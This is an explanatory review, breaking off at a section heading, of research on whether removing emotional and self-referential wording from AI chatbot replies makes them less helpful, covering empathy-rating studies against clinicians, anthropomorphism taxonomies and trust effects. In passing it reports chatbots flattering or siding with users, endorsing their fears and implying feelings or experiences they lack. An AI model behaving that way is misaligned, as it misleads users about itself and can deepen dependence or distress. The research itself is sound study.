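# Does suppressing affective and self-referential language make AI models less helpful in sensitive conversations?

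## What would a flat style remove, and what would count as a cost?

Most people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for work, study or information, but some conversations are personal. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults before an experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third of them had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots and rarely through companion apps.

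The models tend to answer such messages the way a sympathetic friend would. For *That Breaks My Heart*, Oliver (2026) typed the same invented stories into four chatbots. In one story, a family missed a wild parakeet that used to visit their balcony, and Microsoft's Copilot answered, "That breaks my heart." In another, Oliver claimed to have burned a tongue on coffee, and Claude's reply began, "Ugh, that's the worst!"

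Some developers, researchers and lawmakers want AI models to sound less like a person. They favor a flat style, which is neutral and task-focused, with little affective language (wording about the user's or the model's emotions) and little self-referential language (wording in which the model refers to itself). What users would lose depends on which wording is removed, and an "emotional" reply usually mixes several largely unrelated kinds.

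### Four kinds of language

A reply can name or validate the user's feeling. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) describes validation as calling someone's feelings understandable, as in "it makes sense that you're angry." Saying this requires no claim about the machine.

A reply can also express a feeling of the model's own. Examples include Copilot's broken heart and the "ugh" and "oh no" that all four of Oliver's chatbots produced in response to a paper cut.

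Plain "I," as in "I'd suggest calling the clinic," is a separate case. English speakers routinely use it without revealing anything about their inner life.

Claims about the model's experience or presence are harder to identify because models often only imply them. Saying "that's the worst" about a burned tongue suggests that the speaker has burned one. When Oliver reminisced about high-school athletics, Claude mentioned "the smell of a sun-warmed track," which suggests that it has smelled one. Promises such as "I'm here for you, whatever happens" also imply presence, but a program that runs when someone types to it isn't present in the way a friend in the room is.

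Suppose someone writes, late on a Thursday night, "I had a biopsy on Tuesday and the result won't be in until Monday. I can't sleep." The four invented replies below all give the same piece of information and the same two practical steps.

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Full style | Oh no, my heart aches for you. I know how long these nights get, and I'll be right here with you until Monday. Waiting for a result like this is frightening, and it makes sense that you can't sleep. A wait of several days is normal and doesn't mean the news is bad. I'd call the clinic tomorrow and ask whether someone will phone you before the report goes online. I'd also write your questions down tonight. |
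| No claims of feeling, experience or presence | Waiting for a result like this is frightening, and it makes sense that you can't sleep. A wait of several days is normal and doesn't mean the news is bad. I'd call the clinic tomorrow and ask whether someone will phone you before the report goes online. I'd also write your questions down tonight. |
| No "I" either | Waiting for a result like this is frightening, and it makes sense that you can't sleep. A wait of several days is normal and doesn't mean the news is bad. Call the clinic tomorrow and ask whether someone will phone you before the report goes online. Write your questions down tonight. |
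| Fully flat | A wait of several days is normal and does not indicate a bad result. Call the clinic tomorrow and ask whether someone will phone before the report goes online. Write down any questions tonight. |

Removing the claims of feeling, experience and presence deletes two sentences, and removing "I" changes the opening of two more. The sentence about fear and sleeplessness disappears only when the reply is made fully flat. The objection that machines should not pretend to have feelings therefore doesn't apply to the version without "I". An experiment that compared only the full style with the fully flat one could not show which deletions mattered.

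The categories are less distinct than the table makes them look. Oliver noticed that chatbots often phrase an emotional reaction as a fact about the situation ("That really stings"), and "waiting is frightening" has the same grammar. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts 19 kinds of expression that can make a system seem human. It classifies "That's totally understandable" as an expression of emotion, on the grounds that recognizing a feeling suggests a capacity to share it. If that is right, even the first cut would remove validation. But the taxonomy is deliberately broad, and the category seems too wide for present purposes, because a hospital leaflet can include the sentence "waiting for results is frightening" without anyone thinking the leaflet has feelings.

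Self-referential language includes a model's disclaimers about being an AI. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, sorted ChatGPT's replies into 17 behaviors, with self-reference separate from empathy, and one of their examples of self-reference opens with the stock phrase "As an AI language model, I." DeVrio and colleagues point out that "I'm just a language model!" can make a system seem more human, because it suggests that the system can assess itself. A developer who stops a model from talking about itself therefore also stops it from reminding users what it is.

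### What readers perceive

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which means grasping another person's situation and feelings, from affective empathy, which means sharing them. Researchers can study a chatbot's wording without settling whether it is capable of either. The line about fear and sleeplessness shows cognitive empathy, and the one about the aching heart expresses affective empathy. Perceived empathy is how empathetic a reader judges the reply to be.

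Three more terms describe a reader's impressions. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) uses "warmth" to mean friendliness and good intent, as opposed to competence, which is capability. Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities, such as a mind or emotions, to something nonhuman. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party because one expects it to behave well.

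People's trust in a chatbot and their sense of how human it seems can change separately. Kadambi and colleagues had 115 people talk to chatbots instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of affective empathy, cognitive empathy and competence. More affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but did not change trust, while more cognitive empathy increased both. Competence increased trust the most but had no detectable effect on how human the chatbot seemed.

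These distinctions are less clear in ordinary use. When Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who already used AI for emotional support, answers about empathy and human-likeness correlated so closely that the researchers merged them into one factor. This is probably because the chatbots those people know express understanding and talk about themselves in the same replies, so users never encounter one without the other.

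### An inventory of things to delete

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to make a model's text less human-like. It began with 20 earlier papers, which yielded nine types of change, such as cutting first-person pronouns or adding a statement that the speaker is an AI. Of the 11 papers that proposed changes to a system's text, only five had tested whether the changes made it seem less human.

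The researchers then asked 350 American crowdworkers to edit 700 short AI replies from public datasets. Each worker received four replies, and two workers edited each reply. They highlighted whatever seemed human-like, picked reasons from a list, and rewrote the text to make it less human-like. The researchers coded the rewrites in batches until no new type of edit appeared. They ended with 28 types, 15 of which came only from the crowdworkers.

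The inventory has entries for self-reference, memories of a past and claims of physical experience. Validation has no entry of its own and falls under the removal of "empathy or care for a user," together with sympathy, support and compliments. A developer who removed everything on the list would delete the sentence about fear and sleeplessness as well as the reference to the aching heart.

Other entries affect content as well as tone. Crowdworkers removed advice, because giving advice implies an opinion, and they removed information that the user had not asked for, because anticipating a need looks like thinking. The biopsy patient asked no question, so applying those two entries literally would remove almost all of even the fully flat reply. Cheng and colleagues observed that the crowdworkers seemed to be trying to keep replies useful while they cut. Even so, an instruction to make a reply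 "less human-like" could remove content that an instruction to keep the "same content, plainer tone" would preserve.

Deleting a single phrase can also change several things at once. "I'm sorry" conveys an emotion, sympathy for the user and a sense of self, so if an experiment deletes it and helpfulness changes, researchers can't tell which of the three was responsible.

The inventory records what people cut when a researcher asks them to make text less human-like, not what they want to read. When the crowdworkers were asked afterwards whether they preferred more human-like text, their answers covered all five options. They also agreed little about what counted as human-like. Of the replies that at least one reader marked as suggesting a sense of self, only about a quarter were marked that way by a majority of their readers, though the study was designed to collect varied views, not to measure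 agreement.

### The case for suppression and the case against

DeVrio and colleagues collect the main worries. People who see a system as something like a person may trust it beyond its abilities, come to depend on it emotionally, or share sensitive information without understanding who receives it. Deception is a separate complaint because it holds even if nobody is harmed. Oliver argues that a chatbot without feelings mischaracterizes itself whenever it answers as though it had them, even if no developer intended that. Some of these worries have reached lawmakers. In October 2025, for example, California required notices telling minors that a chatbot is not human.

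The complaints do not apply equally to the four kinds of language. The complaint about deception applies to a model's claims that its heart aches or that it remembers similar nights, but hardly at all to "it makes sense that you can't sleep." The complaint about dependence is harder to limit to particular kinds of language, because a person could come to rely on a program that reliably validated them without ever using the word "I."

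Opponents of suppression answer that the wording comforts people, helps them open up and keeps them looking for help. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) provides some evidence on comfort. Participants read replies about an incident of verbal harassment and then rated how able they felt to cope. Their ratings averaged 5.45 after replies from language models and 3.83 after replies from human experts, a gap of more than one standard deviation. This supports the view that AI replies can comfort people, but it does not show whether the affective words caused the effect, because the two sets of replies may have differed in much besides tone.

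Amat-Lefort and colleagues treat feeling safe enough to open up as a precondition for benefiting from emotional support. A patient who receives a clipped answer may not go on to mention a new lump. Yet Karami and colleagues, in their table of benefits and risks, list comfort and fuller engagement as benefits and the disclosure of sensitive information as a risk. Whether the same disclosure counts as a gain depends on where the information goes and what help the person receives in return.

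### A ladder of outcomes

We can call any of this a cost only if we can say what got worse. Five outcomes recur in the research, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to measure. For the biopsy patient, rated empathy is the score that a reader gives the reply. Trust is whether the patient would act on it. Accuracy is whether a wait of several days is in fact normal. Disclosure is whether the patient goes on to mention the lump, and later health is how the patient is sleeping a month from now and whether they kept the follow-up appointment. The outcomes that are easier to measure have some worth in themselves, since a less frightening weekend is good even if it changes nothing about Monday. But an improvement in one outcome is poor evidence of an improvement in the next, because they have different causes.

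Empathy ratings are designed to be separate from accuracy. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), a language model scores counseling replies for empathy from 1 to 5, with instructions to ignore correctness and safety. A compassionate reply containing dangerous advice could therefore earn a 5. The rater is also often not the person in need. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), a study of the stock empathic tactics in AI replies, 500 people rated answers to strangers' posts.

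Readers also often miss when a reply endorses a person's reading of events, which Chi and colleagues distinguish from soothing the person. "It makes sense that you can't sleep" soothes, while "You're right, they would have called by now if it were nothing" endorses the person's fear and could make the weekend worse. Across nearly 9,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, telling the model to answer as a close friend increased both soothing and endorsement, while telling it to answer as a therapist increased soothing and reduced endorsement. Lay raters found the two styles about equally helpful and caught only 60 percent of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had marked.

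Trusting a model helps people only if its advice is good. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live-chat experiment in which people rated a model that sided with them higher for quality and trust, but talking to it left them less willing to repair the conflict they had described. People may also follow advice that does little for them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in which 75 percent of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o followed its advice, but their well-being did not improve.

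In the longer of two trials by Kirk and colleagues, people chatted every weekday for four weeks with a model that the researchers had steered toward or away from a "relationship-seeking" style, which combined simulated emotion, humor, claimed experience and self-disclosure. On 100-point scales, the relationship-seeking versions left people feeling about 10 points better understood and 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information, but also 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ, and neither did emotional or social health at the end of the month. Because the researchers varied these features together, the trial can't show which of them caused each effect.

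People can also rate a less empathetic assistant higher but do better with a more empathetic one. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of an exercise coach that differed only in how empathetic they were, and 13 people used all three over six weeks. The participants had trouble telling the versions apart, and often rated the unempathetic one as more engaging and more useful. Yet average step counts rose more with the empathetic versions, and the fewest people dropped out when the most empathetic coach came first. A developer who chose by ratings would have picked the version with the smallest average increase in steps, though 13 people are far too few to settle anything.

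## Why are AI replies rated as more empathetic than clinicians'?

When researchers compare chatbots' and clinicians' replies to patients, readers usually rate the chatbots' as more empathetic. This result supports keeping affective language in AI models only if phrases such as "I'm sorry you're going through this," which chatbots readily produce, caused the higher ratings. The replies also differ in many ways besides tone, and those differences could explain the ratings instead.

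The comparison goes back to Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), who had clinicians rate ChatGPT's answers to 195 questions from a medical forum on Reddit against the answers physicians had posted. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed that study and 14 others from the following year, all using questions or messages from real patients. In 13 of the 15, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the human professionals. The other two, both in dermatology, favored the humans. Thirteen studies, not quite the same 13, reported figures that could be pooled, giving a standardized mean difference of 0.87 in the chatbots' favor (95 percent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

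### How large the gap is

A standardized mean difference of 0.87 is easier to interpret as a probability. If the scores of AI and human replies follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI reply has a 73 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human reply, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 65 and 80 percent. The calculation uses the AI score minus the human score, which also follows a bell curve. Its mean is 0.87 standard deviations, and its spread is √2 times that of the original scores because the two replies vary independently. The probability that this difference is above zero is Φ(0.87/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point.

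Howcroft and colleagues report the same figure, 73 percent. They describe the gap as roughly two points on a 10-point scale, but this is accurate only if scores on such a scale have a standard deviation of about 2.3. Most of the studies used five-point scales.

The results behind the average also vary widely. The table lists eight of the 13 pooled comparisons, with the same conversion applied to each in the last column.

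| Subject of the patients' messages | Humans who replied | Standardized mean difference | Chance that the AI reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a hospital | Patient relations officers | 2.08 | 93% |
| General health, on Reddit | Physicians | 1.91 | 91% |
| Mental health, on a forum | Licensed mental health professionals | 0.97 | 75% |
| Autism | Physicians | 0.80 | 71% |
| Internal medicine, through a patient portal | Physicians, nurses and frontline staff | 0.48 | 63% |
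| Lupus | Rheumatologists | 0.23 | 56% |
| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | 0.15 | 54% |
| Skin conditions | Dermatologists | −0.99 | 24% |

An estimated 97 percent of the variation between these studies reflects real differences rather than chance (I² = 97%). The 73 percent figure is therefore an average over settings in which the AI reply is nearly always rated more empathetic, settings in which it has only a slight edge, and one in which the clinician's reply is usually rated higher.

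The second dermatology study isn't in the table because it reported no usable figures. Its coders counted statements of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion in replies from dermatologists and from Med-PaLM 2, a model for medical questions, but nobody rated the replies. The dermatologists made more of these statements in total, but the model, which had not been instructed to sound empathetic, made more compassionate ones.

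Two other reviews also found that AI replies were rated as more empathetic. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) covers ten studies and pools four of them, for a standardized mean difference of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). This is weaker support than it looks, because six of the ten studies, including three of the four pooled, also appear in Howcroft and colleagues' review. The fourth pooled study, on inflammatory bowel disease, found almost no difference. Using Howcroft and colleagues' figures for the three shared studies and zero for the fourth gives a simple average of about 0.6, so the newer review must have calculated larger effects from some of the same data. It acknowledges having to fill in missing measures of spread.

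Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, looked beyond medicine at emotional support in general. All 19 effects they drew on favored AI-written text. They also found that people score a text lower when they believe an AI wrote it, and that they still tend to prefer empathy from a human.

The finding that AI replies are rated as more empathetic than clinicians' is well established for written replies whose author the reader doesn't know, but the size of the difference is much less certain. The models studied are also old. Howcroft and colleagues pooled only studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the four GPT-3.5 studies alone gave a difference of 0.51 that was not statistically significant.

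### Who replied and who judged

The raters in the 15 studies were clinicians, students, laypeople, or patients standing in for the person asking, so nobody rated a reply to their own question. The lupus study suggests how much the choice of rater matters. Rheumatologists rated ChatGPT-4's replies clearly above rheumatologists' replies only when the text was in Chinese, and patients did so only when it was in English.

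Raters may also miss problems that matter more than tone. In one study that both medical reviews cover, physicians flagged a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful, but patients still rated those answers as highly useful.

Fourteen of the 15 studies used an unvalidated measure of empathy, typically a single question such as "How empathetic or friendly is the response?" *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (Howick, 2025), an article for general readers by one of the reviewers, describes the tools as validated, but the review counts only one that was, the CARE measure. CARE has ten items on matters such as listening, understanding and shared decisions, and its scores range from 10 to 50. People with multiple sclerosis rated ChatGPT's answers 1.38 points above neurologists' on this scale, the smallest lead for AI in the pool. This result is consistent with the suspicion that single-question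 scales inflate the gap, but the study covered only four questions, so the better scale may not be the reason for the smaller lead.

In most of the studies, the clinicians were answering strangers. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, caution that a physician who volunteers an anonymous answer on a forum may write quite differently to their own patients. According to Howcroft and colleagues, clinicians were replying to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies. AI led by 0.48 in the portal study in the table and trailed by 0.99 in the dermatology study. This setting is the most like ordinary care, but the results are split, and two studies can't establish a pattern.

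All the comparisons also use text, which leaves out the nods, tone of voice and willingness to sit in silence that convey much of a clinician's empathy. Most cover only one reply. The inflammatory bowel disease study included some longer consultations, and in those, readers found ChatGPT less empathetic than the physicians. The 2026 medical review suggests that ChatGPT may miss emotional cues from one turn to the next.

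Patients sometimes rate chatbot replies as no more empathetic than physicians'. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients With Cancer*, a panel of patients rated physicians' and a chatbot's replies to requests for information. Both had a median empathy score of 4, but the physicians' replies received the top score more often.

### Length, haste and general approval

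The most obvious alternative explanation to tone is that AI replies are longer. In the original Reddit comparison, ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. Newer models also write longer answers than physicians. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions from a telehealth website to two chatbots in 2025. The physicians' answers averaged 194 words, ChatGPT's 477 and Gemini's 889.

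A longer reply has more room for sympathy, and readers may also take its length as a sign of effort. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal. They gave the physicians 2.4 for length and 3.2 for empathy, and the AI 3.4 and 4.1. When the questions were harder, the physicians' answers came closer to the ideal length and their empathy scores rose. Howcroft and colleagues describe a more direct test, on questions about breast reconstruction. ChatGPT's full-length answers scored significantly higher for empathy than the clinicians' answers, but its brief ones did not.

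Length probably doesn't fully explain the difference. For *Empathy on Demand*, the study of verbal harassment, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand collected 3,652 supportive replies from language models, laypeople and mental health professionals. They had GPT-4o score each one for perspective-taking, emotional validation and encouragement to act. The models still scored higher after the researchers controlled for word count, but GPT-4o seems to have exaggerated the differences. It scored the models more than four standard deviations above the professionals on every feature. When 431 people judged a sample of the replies, the gaps were between about half and one standard deviation. The researchers reported the length-controlled results for GPT-4o's scores but not for the human ratings.

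Clinicians may also be rated as less empathetic because they are rushed. Howick argues that health systems have turned doctors into robots, noting that they spend about a third of their time on paperwork and records and that at least a third of general practitioners report burnout. A clinician with a full inbox writes two lines, which read as cold. If haste explains the gap in ratings, the gap reflects clinicians' working conditions more than any talent for empathy in AI.

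Another possible explanation is that people protect themselves by withdrawing from someone in great distress, which a program has no need to do. Bergner and colleagues predicted this withdrawal but didn't find it when they compared replies to a mild insult ("You're an idiot") with replies to a severe one ("You deserve to die"). The professionals' scores for perspective-taking rose from 2.39 to 2.89 out of 7 in the severe case, while the models' rose only from 5.78 to 5.95, so the gap narrowed slightly. The same happened for validation and encouragement to act. But these professionals were answering a researcher's prompt, so the result may not apply to clinicians writing at the end of a long shift.

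In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Ong mentions another advantage, that an AI is available at 2 a.m. and never gets tired. This could matter a great deal to users, but it can't explain the ratings, because the raters saw a finished text and didn't know how long anyone had waited for it.

Empathy ratings may also reflect readers' general impression of a reply. In *Professional Quality and Empathy of Responses Provided by AI and Dentists*, average empathy and quality scores had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ruben and colleagues asked people to rate replies on empathy, quality, trust, how good they were, and how much they would like a doctor to answer that way. All five ratings followed the same pattern. If readers who find an answer thorough rate it highly on everything, its empathy score partly measures thoroughness.

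General approval can't fully explain the empathy ratings either, because raters sometimes scored empathy differently from other qualities. In the autism study, evaluators scored ChatGPT-4 higher than the physicians for empathy but slightly lower for usefulness. When they had to choose, 47 percent preferred the physicians' answers and 35 percent preferred ChatGPT's. In the bowel disease study, ChatGPT's answers were rated more complete than the specialists' but no more empathetic. So at least some raters were judging something they considered separate from helpfulness.

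### One comparison, many differences

A study that compares AI replies with clinicians' replies measures the combined effect of all the differences between them. Suppose the AI replies score one point higher. Length and fuller advice might each add half a point, and tone nothing. Or length and advice might together add a point and a half, while the tone lowers the score by half a point because readers find it cloying. The gap is one point in both cases, but in the second, removing the affective language would raise the scores.

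More raters or questions wouldn't solve this, since they only measure the total more precisely. Statistical controls help a little, but only for features that somebody has measured, and some features can't be cleanly separated. For example, a sentence of sympathy also makes a reply longer. Controlling for length may therefore remove part of the effect of sympathy, but without that control, an effect of length may be mistaken for an effect of sympathy.

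The advice also differs. In Bergner and colleagues' study, the language models suggested an average of 5.6 ways of coping per reply, while the human supporters suggested 1.3. About 65 percent of the models' suggestions involved facing the problem, for instance by reporting the harasser or seeking support, compared with 44 percent of the professionals'. Most of the rest involved avoiding it. The people who felt better able to cope after reading a model's reply may simply have liked having a plan.

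In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated the empathy of letters about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. The letters were written by physicians, by AI, or by AI and then revised by physicians. An estimated 43 percent of scores were 4 or more for the physicians' letters, 42 percent for the AI letters, and 85 percent for the revised drafts. The first two figures suggest that whether a physician or an AI wrote a letter explains little about its rating. The revisions made a large difference, but the comparison doesn't show whether this came from warmth, accuracy, or a detail that only a doctor on the ward would have thought to add.

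*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) also criticizes claims of AI's superior empathy for relying on experiments in which researchers prompted models to write empathetic replies to short emotional passages. This criticism applies to much of the research on emotional support, but less to the medical comparisons, where, according to Howcroft and colleagues, researchers did not tell the chatbots to emphasize empathy. The medical chatbots' tone was their default, so a developer who imposed a flat style would be changing that default.

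### Ten tactics

Readers of an anonymous reply can judge its empathy only by its words, and even among people, feeling empathy and expressing it in writing are different abilities. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) used questionnaires to measure people's general tendency to empathize, and language models to score how empathetically the same people wrote to someone in difficulty. The questionnaire scores did not predict the writing scores. Participants tended to believe they had communicated empathy because they had felt it.

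The most detailed account of the wording is *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, by Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues. They defined ten "tactics" identifiable in a text. In their first study, three language models and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field replied to Reddit posts about relationships, work, mental health and similar problems. Human coders then marked every phrase in the 593 replies. The table gives an example of each tactic and the range across the three models. This report adds the third column, which notes what each example implies about the writer.

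| Tactic | Example | What it implies about the writer | Share of models' replies that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" | Nothing beyond understanding | 97–100% |
| Validation | "You're not overreacting" | Nothing | 90–96% |
| Advice | "Definitely talk to your boss" | Nothing | 89–99% |
| Information | "Flying is the safest form of travel" | Nothing | 94% and 88% for two models; no figure in the text for the third |
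| Empowerment | "You are going to get through this" | Nothing | No figure in the text |
| Reappraisal | "That was out of your control" | Nothing | No figure in the text |
| Questioning | "How are you feeling?" | Interest | 1–11% |
| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry to hear that" | A feeling | No figure in the text |
| Assistance | "I'm here for you if you want to talk" | Presence | 0–11% |
| Self-disclosure | "I've had that happen to me before too" | A past | 0% |

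The models almost always restated the person's situation, told them that their feelings made sense, and gave advice. None of the models' replies in this study claimed a similar experience, while 17 percent of the human writers' replies did. Two of the three models never offered to be there for the person. The models therefore rarely or never used the self-referential language that critics find most deceptive, such as claims to a past and promises to be there. Oliver's chatbots did claim human experiences, such as a sun-warmed running track and burned tongues, but Oliver was making small talk with chatbot products, while the models in this study were instructed to write 100 to 150 words as a peer supporter.

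Emotional expression is the tactic that matters most to the dispute over suppression, and the hardest to quantify. Gueorguieva and colleagues plot its frequency in a chart but don't state the number. Their category includes claims of feeling such as "I'm so sorry," but also "Wow," any emoji, and opinions such as "I think you've put a lot of effort into this." It also includes "That's devastating," although "That's hard" counts as validation. A count of emotional expression would therefore overstate how often the models claimed to feel something.

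### The template

The models also used their tactics in much the same order. The researchers represented each reply as a string of letters, one for each tactic, and merged consecutive uses of the same tactic into a single letter. They then searched for a pattern that would fit as many strings as possible. The resulting pattern starts with an optional emotional expression, followed by one or more rounds of paraphrasing and validation, in any order. An optional emotional expression or encouragement follows, and then a stretch of advice, information and further paraphrasing. The longest version adds two cycles in which a stretch of validation, encouragement, reappraisal or emotional expression leads into more advice and information.

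The researchers measured how many replies matched the pattern and how much of each matching reply it covered. The longest version of the pattern also accepted replies that ended where a shorter version would. It matched between 83 and 90 percent of the models' replies and covered 85 to 92 percent of the tactics in the matching replies. It matched only 40 percent of the human writers' replies.

The pattern may have fit the first set of data well only because the researchers derived it from that data, so they tested it on new material. They had newer versions of the three models answer 1,000 more Reddit posts and compared the replies with the most popular comment of at least 100 words under each post. The pattern matched 60 to 83 percent of the models' replies, but only 6 percent of the comments. Instead, 68 percent of the comments included a story about the commenter. A language model coded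 the text in this second study, and it was only moderately accurate at recognizing validation and emotional expression, so the exact figures are less reliable than those from the first.

Of the four replies to the biopsy patient in the opening section, the version without claims of feeling, experience or presence fits the template throughout. It begins with validation ("Waiting for a result like this is frightening"), restates that the patient can't sleep, gives a piece of information and ends with advice. Deleting "I" doesn't affect the fit. The full-style version opens with an aching heart, which fits, but then claims to know such nights and promises to stay until Monday, which are not part of the template. The fully flat version doesn't fit either, because it goes straight to information. The two replies that validate the patient and make no claims about the machine are therefore the most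 similar to a typical AI reply in this study.

None of this shows that readers like the template itself. Gueorguieva and colleagues used empathy ratings to compare writers, but did not test whether replies with more of a given tactic scored higher. They describe the template as well liked because AI replies in general are well liked. By their count, only one earlier study had linked particular wording to empathy ratings. In that study, *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) found that people rated replies by three models as more empathic than human replies, and looked for the word sequences that best predicted high ratings.

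There is also some reason to doubt that the choice of tactics is the secret. The trained human writers paraphrased in 91 percent of their replies and gave advice in 89 percent, much like the models. When the researchers ranked the tactics by how often each group used them, the rankings were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The people used about as many different tactics in each reply, and their replies were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's or longer than the other models'. What set the models apart was consistency. A model that validates in nine replies out of ten will have a better average than people who do it well but forget more often, even if its validation is no better than theirs. (Some of the human writers may also have used AI, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.)

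### What coders found in the physicians' replies

Ruben and colleagues linked the wording of medical replies to their ratings. They used 65 questions from the original Reddit comparison, each with a physician's answer and one from ChatGPT. A total of 1,454 people each read one question and one answer, and rated the answer as if they had asked the question themselves. ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.25 out of 5 for empathy and the physicians' averaged 2.60, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. ChatGPT's answers scored higher whether or not readers believed a physician had written the answer they read.

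Eleven research assistants, who did not know that a chatbot had written any of the answers, then scored them for 13 features. The biggest difference was that the physicians seemed more hurried, by 1.82 standard deviations. The chatbot's answers showed more active listening (1.57), used more collaborative language (1.56), encouraged follow-up more (1.44), had a clearer structure (1.38) and contained more medical information (1.28). They also contained more validation or expressed concern (0.79), praise for seeking help (0.66) and reassurance (0.44), but these gaps were smaller. Judging by these scores, ChatGPT differed from the physicians more in thoroughness and organization than in emotional language.

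In one pair of answers that Ruben and colleagues reprint, ChatGPT and a physician respond to a 28-year-old who was panicking about a possible narrowing of the aorta. The patient had read that people who go without treatment in infancy live to 35 on average. Both answers begin by saying sorry. ChatGPT's adds, "It is understandable that you are feeling anxious," explains the condition in an orderly way, and suggests talking to a mental health professional. The physician's is messier and more abrupt, but it addresses the number that caused the panic by pointing out that it describes people who never get treatment. ChatGPT's answer says only that the outlook depends on many factors. A coder would find more validation and structure in ChatGPT's answer, but the patient might well have found the physician's more comforting.

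Ruben and colleagues next examined which features went with high empathy ratings, statistically grouping those that overlapped. One group, called relationship-oriented, combined validation, reassurance, active listening, praise, nonjudgmental language and attention to the patient's emotional and social situation. It predicted higher ratings for both the chatbot's and the physicians' answers. Seeming unhurried and using collaborative language also predicted higher ratings for the chatbot's answers, while clear structure and encouragement to follow up did so for the physicians'. Together, the groups accounted for 62 percent of the variation in ratings of the physicians' answers but 22 percent for the chatbot's.

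This is the best evidence so far that relational wording contributes to the ratings, because it holds among answers by the same kind of author and so can't be explained by other differences between chatbots and physicians. But it is still a correlation. A physician who validates a patient's fear may also give better explanations, and readers may be responding to those. The grouping also makes it impossible to say whether validation mattered more than active listening or praise.

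These results are hard to apply to the question of suppression, mainly because a single code covered "validation of emotion/experience or expressing concern." That code would have counted both "it's understandable that you're worried" and "I'm concerned for you," so a developer considering deleting only the second kind of sentence can't tell from these results what would be lost.

### From frequency to effect

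Emotional sentences make up a small part of what chatbots write to patients. Burns and colleagues coded every sentence in their 300 answers for emotion, and neutral content was the largest category in all the physicians' answers and in 99 of the 100 from each chatbot. Chatbots included some emotion more reliably, since only one of their 200 answers contained none, compared with 13 of the physicians' 100. However, the researchers collected no ratings, and some of the emotions they counted, such as fear, came from warnings rather than sympathy.

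Ratings that separate the kinds of empathy suggest that readers can find a reply empathetic without believing that the writer shares their feelings. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated written advice from a language model and from humans. The model's advice scored 0.67 points higher on cognitive empathy (understanding) and 0.35 points higher on motivational empathy (wanting to help). Across both sources, average ratings were about 3.8 for cognitive empathy and 4.1 for motivational empathy, but only about 3.2 for emotional empathy (sharing feelings).

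Models most often respond to distress by paraphrasing the problem, validating the feeling, and offering advice and information. They can do all of this without claiming to have feelings, a past or a presence, so a model that dropped those claims could keep nearly everything in the template Gueorguieva and colleagues describe. A model with a fully flat style would lose the validation and perhaps much of the paraphrasing, which are among the features associated with higher ratings in Ruben and colleagues' study.

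But how often a phrase appears is a poor guide to how much it contributes. Paraphrasing occurs in nearly every AI reply, so its presence can't explain why some AI replies score higher than others. "I'm so sorry" is only three words, but it often opens the reply and may affect how a frightened person reads the rest. The only way to find out how much one kind of wording contributes is to change it, keep the rest of the reply the same, and see whether the ratings change.

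## Does a model need to claim a feeling, or only to show understanding?

The evidence so far suggests that a model could stop claiming feelings with little loss of trust, though people would probably find it slightly less empathetic. Several research teams have varied the kind of empathy a chatbot expresses and measured how people's ratings changed. In some experiments, people trusted a chatbot more when it showed that it understood them, and expressions of shared feeling added nothing. In others, people preferred the more emotional version. The sentences the chatbots displayed and the questions people answered about them explain much of this apparent conflict.

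### Turning empathy up and down

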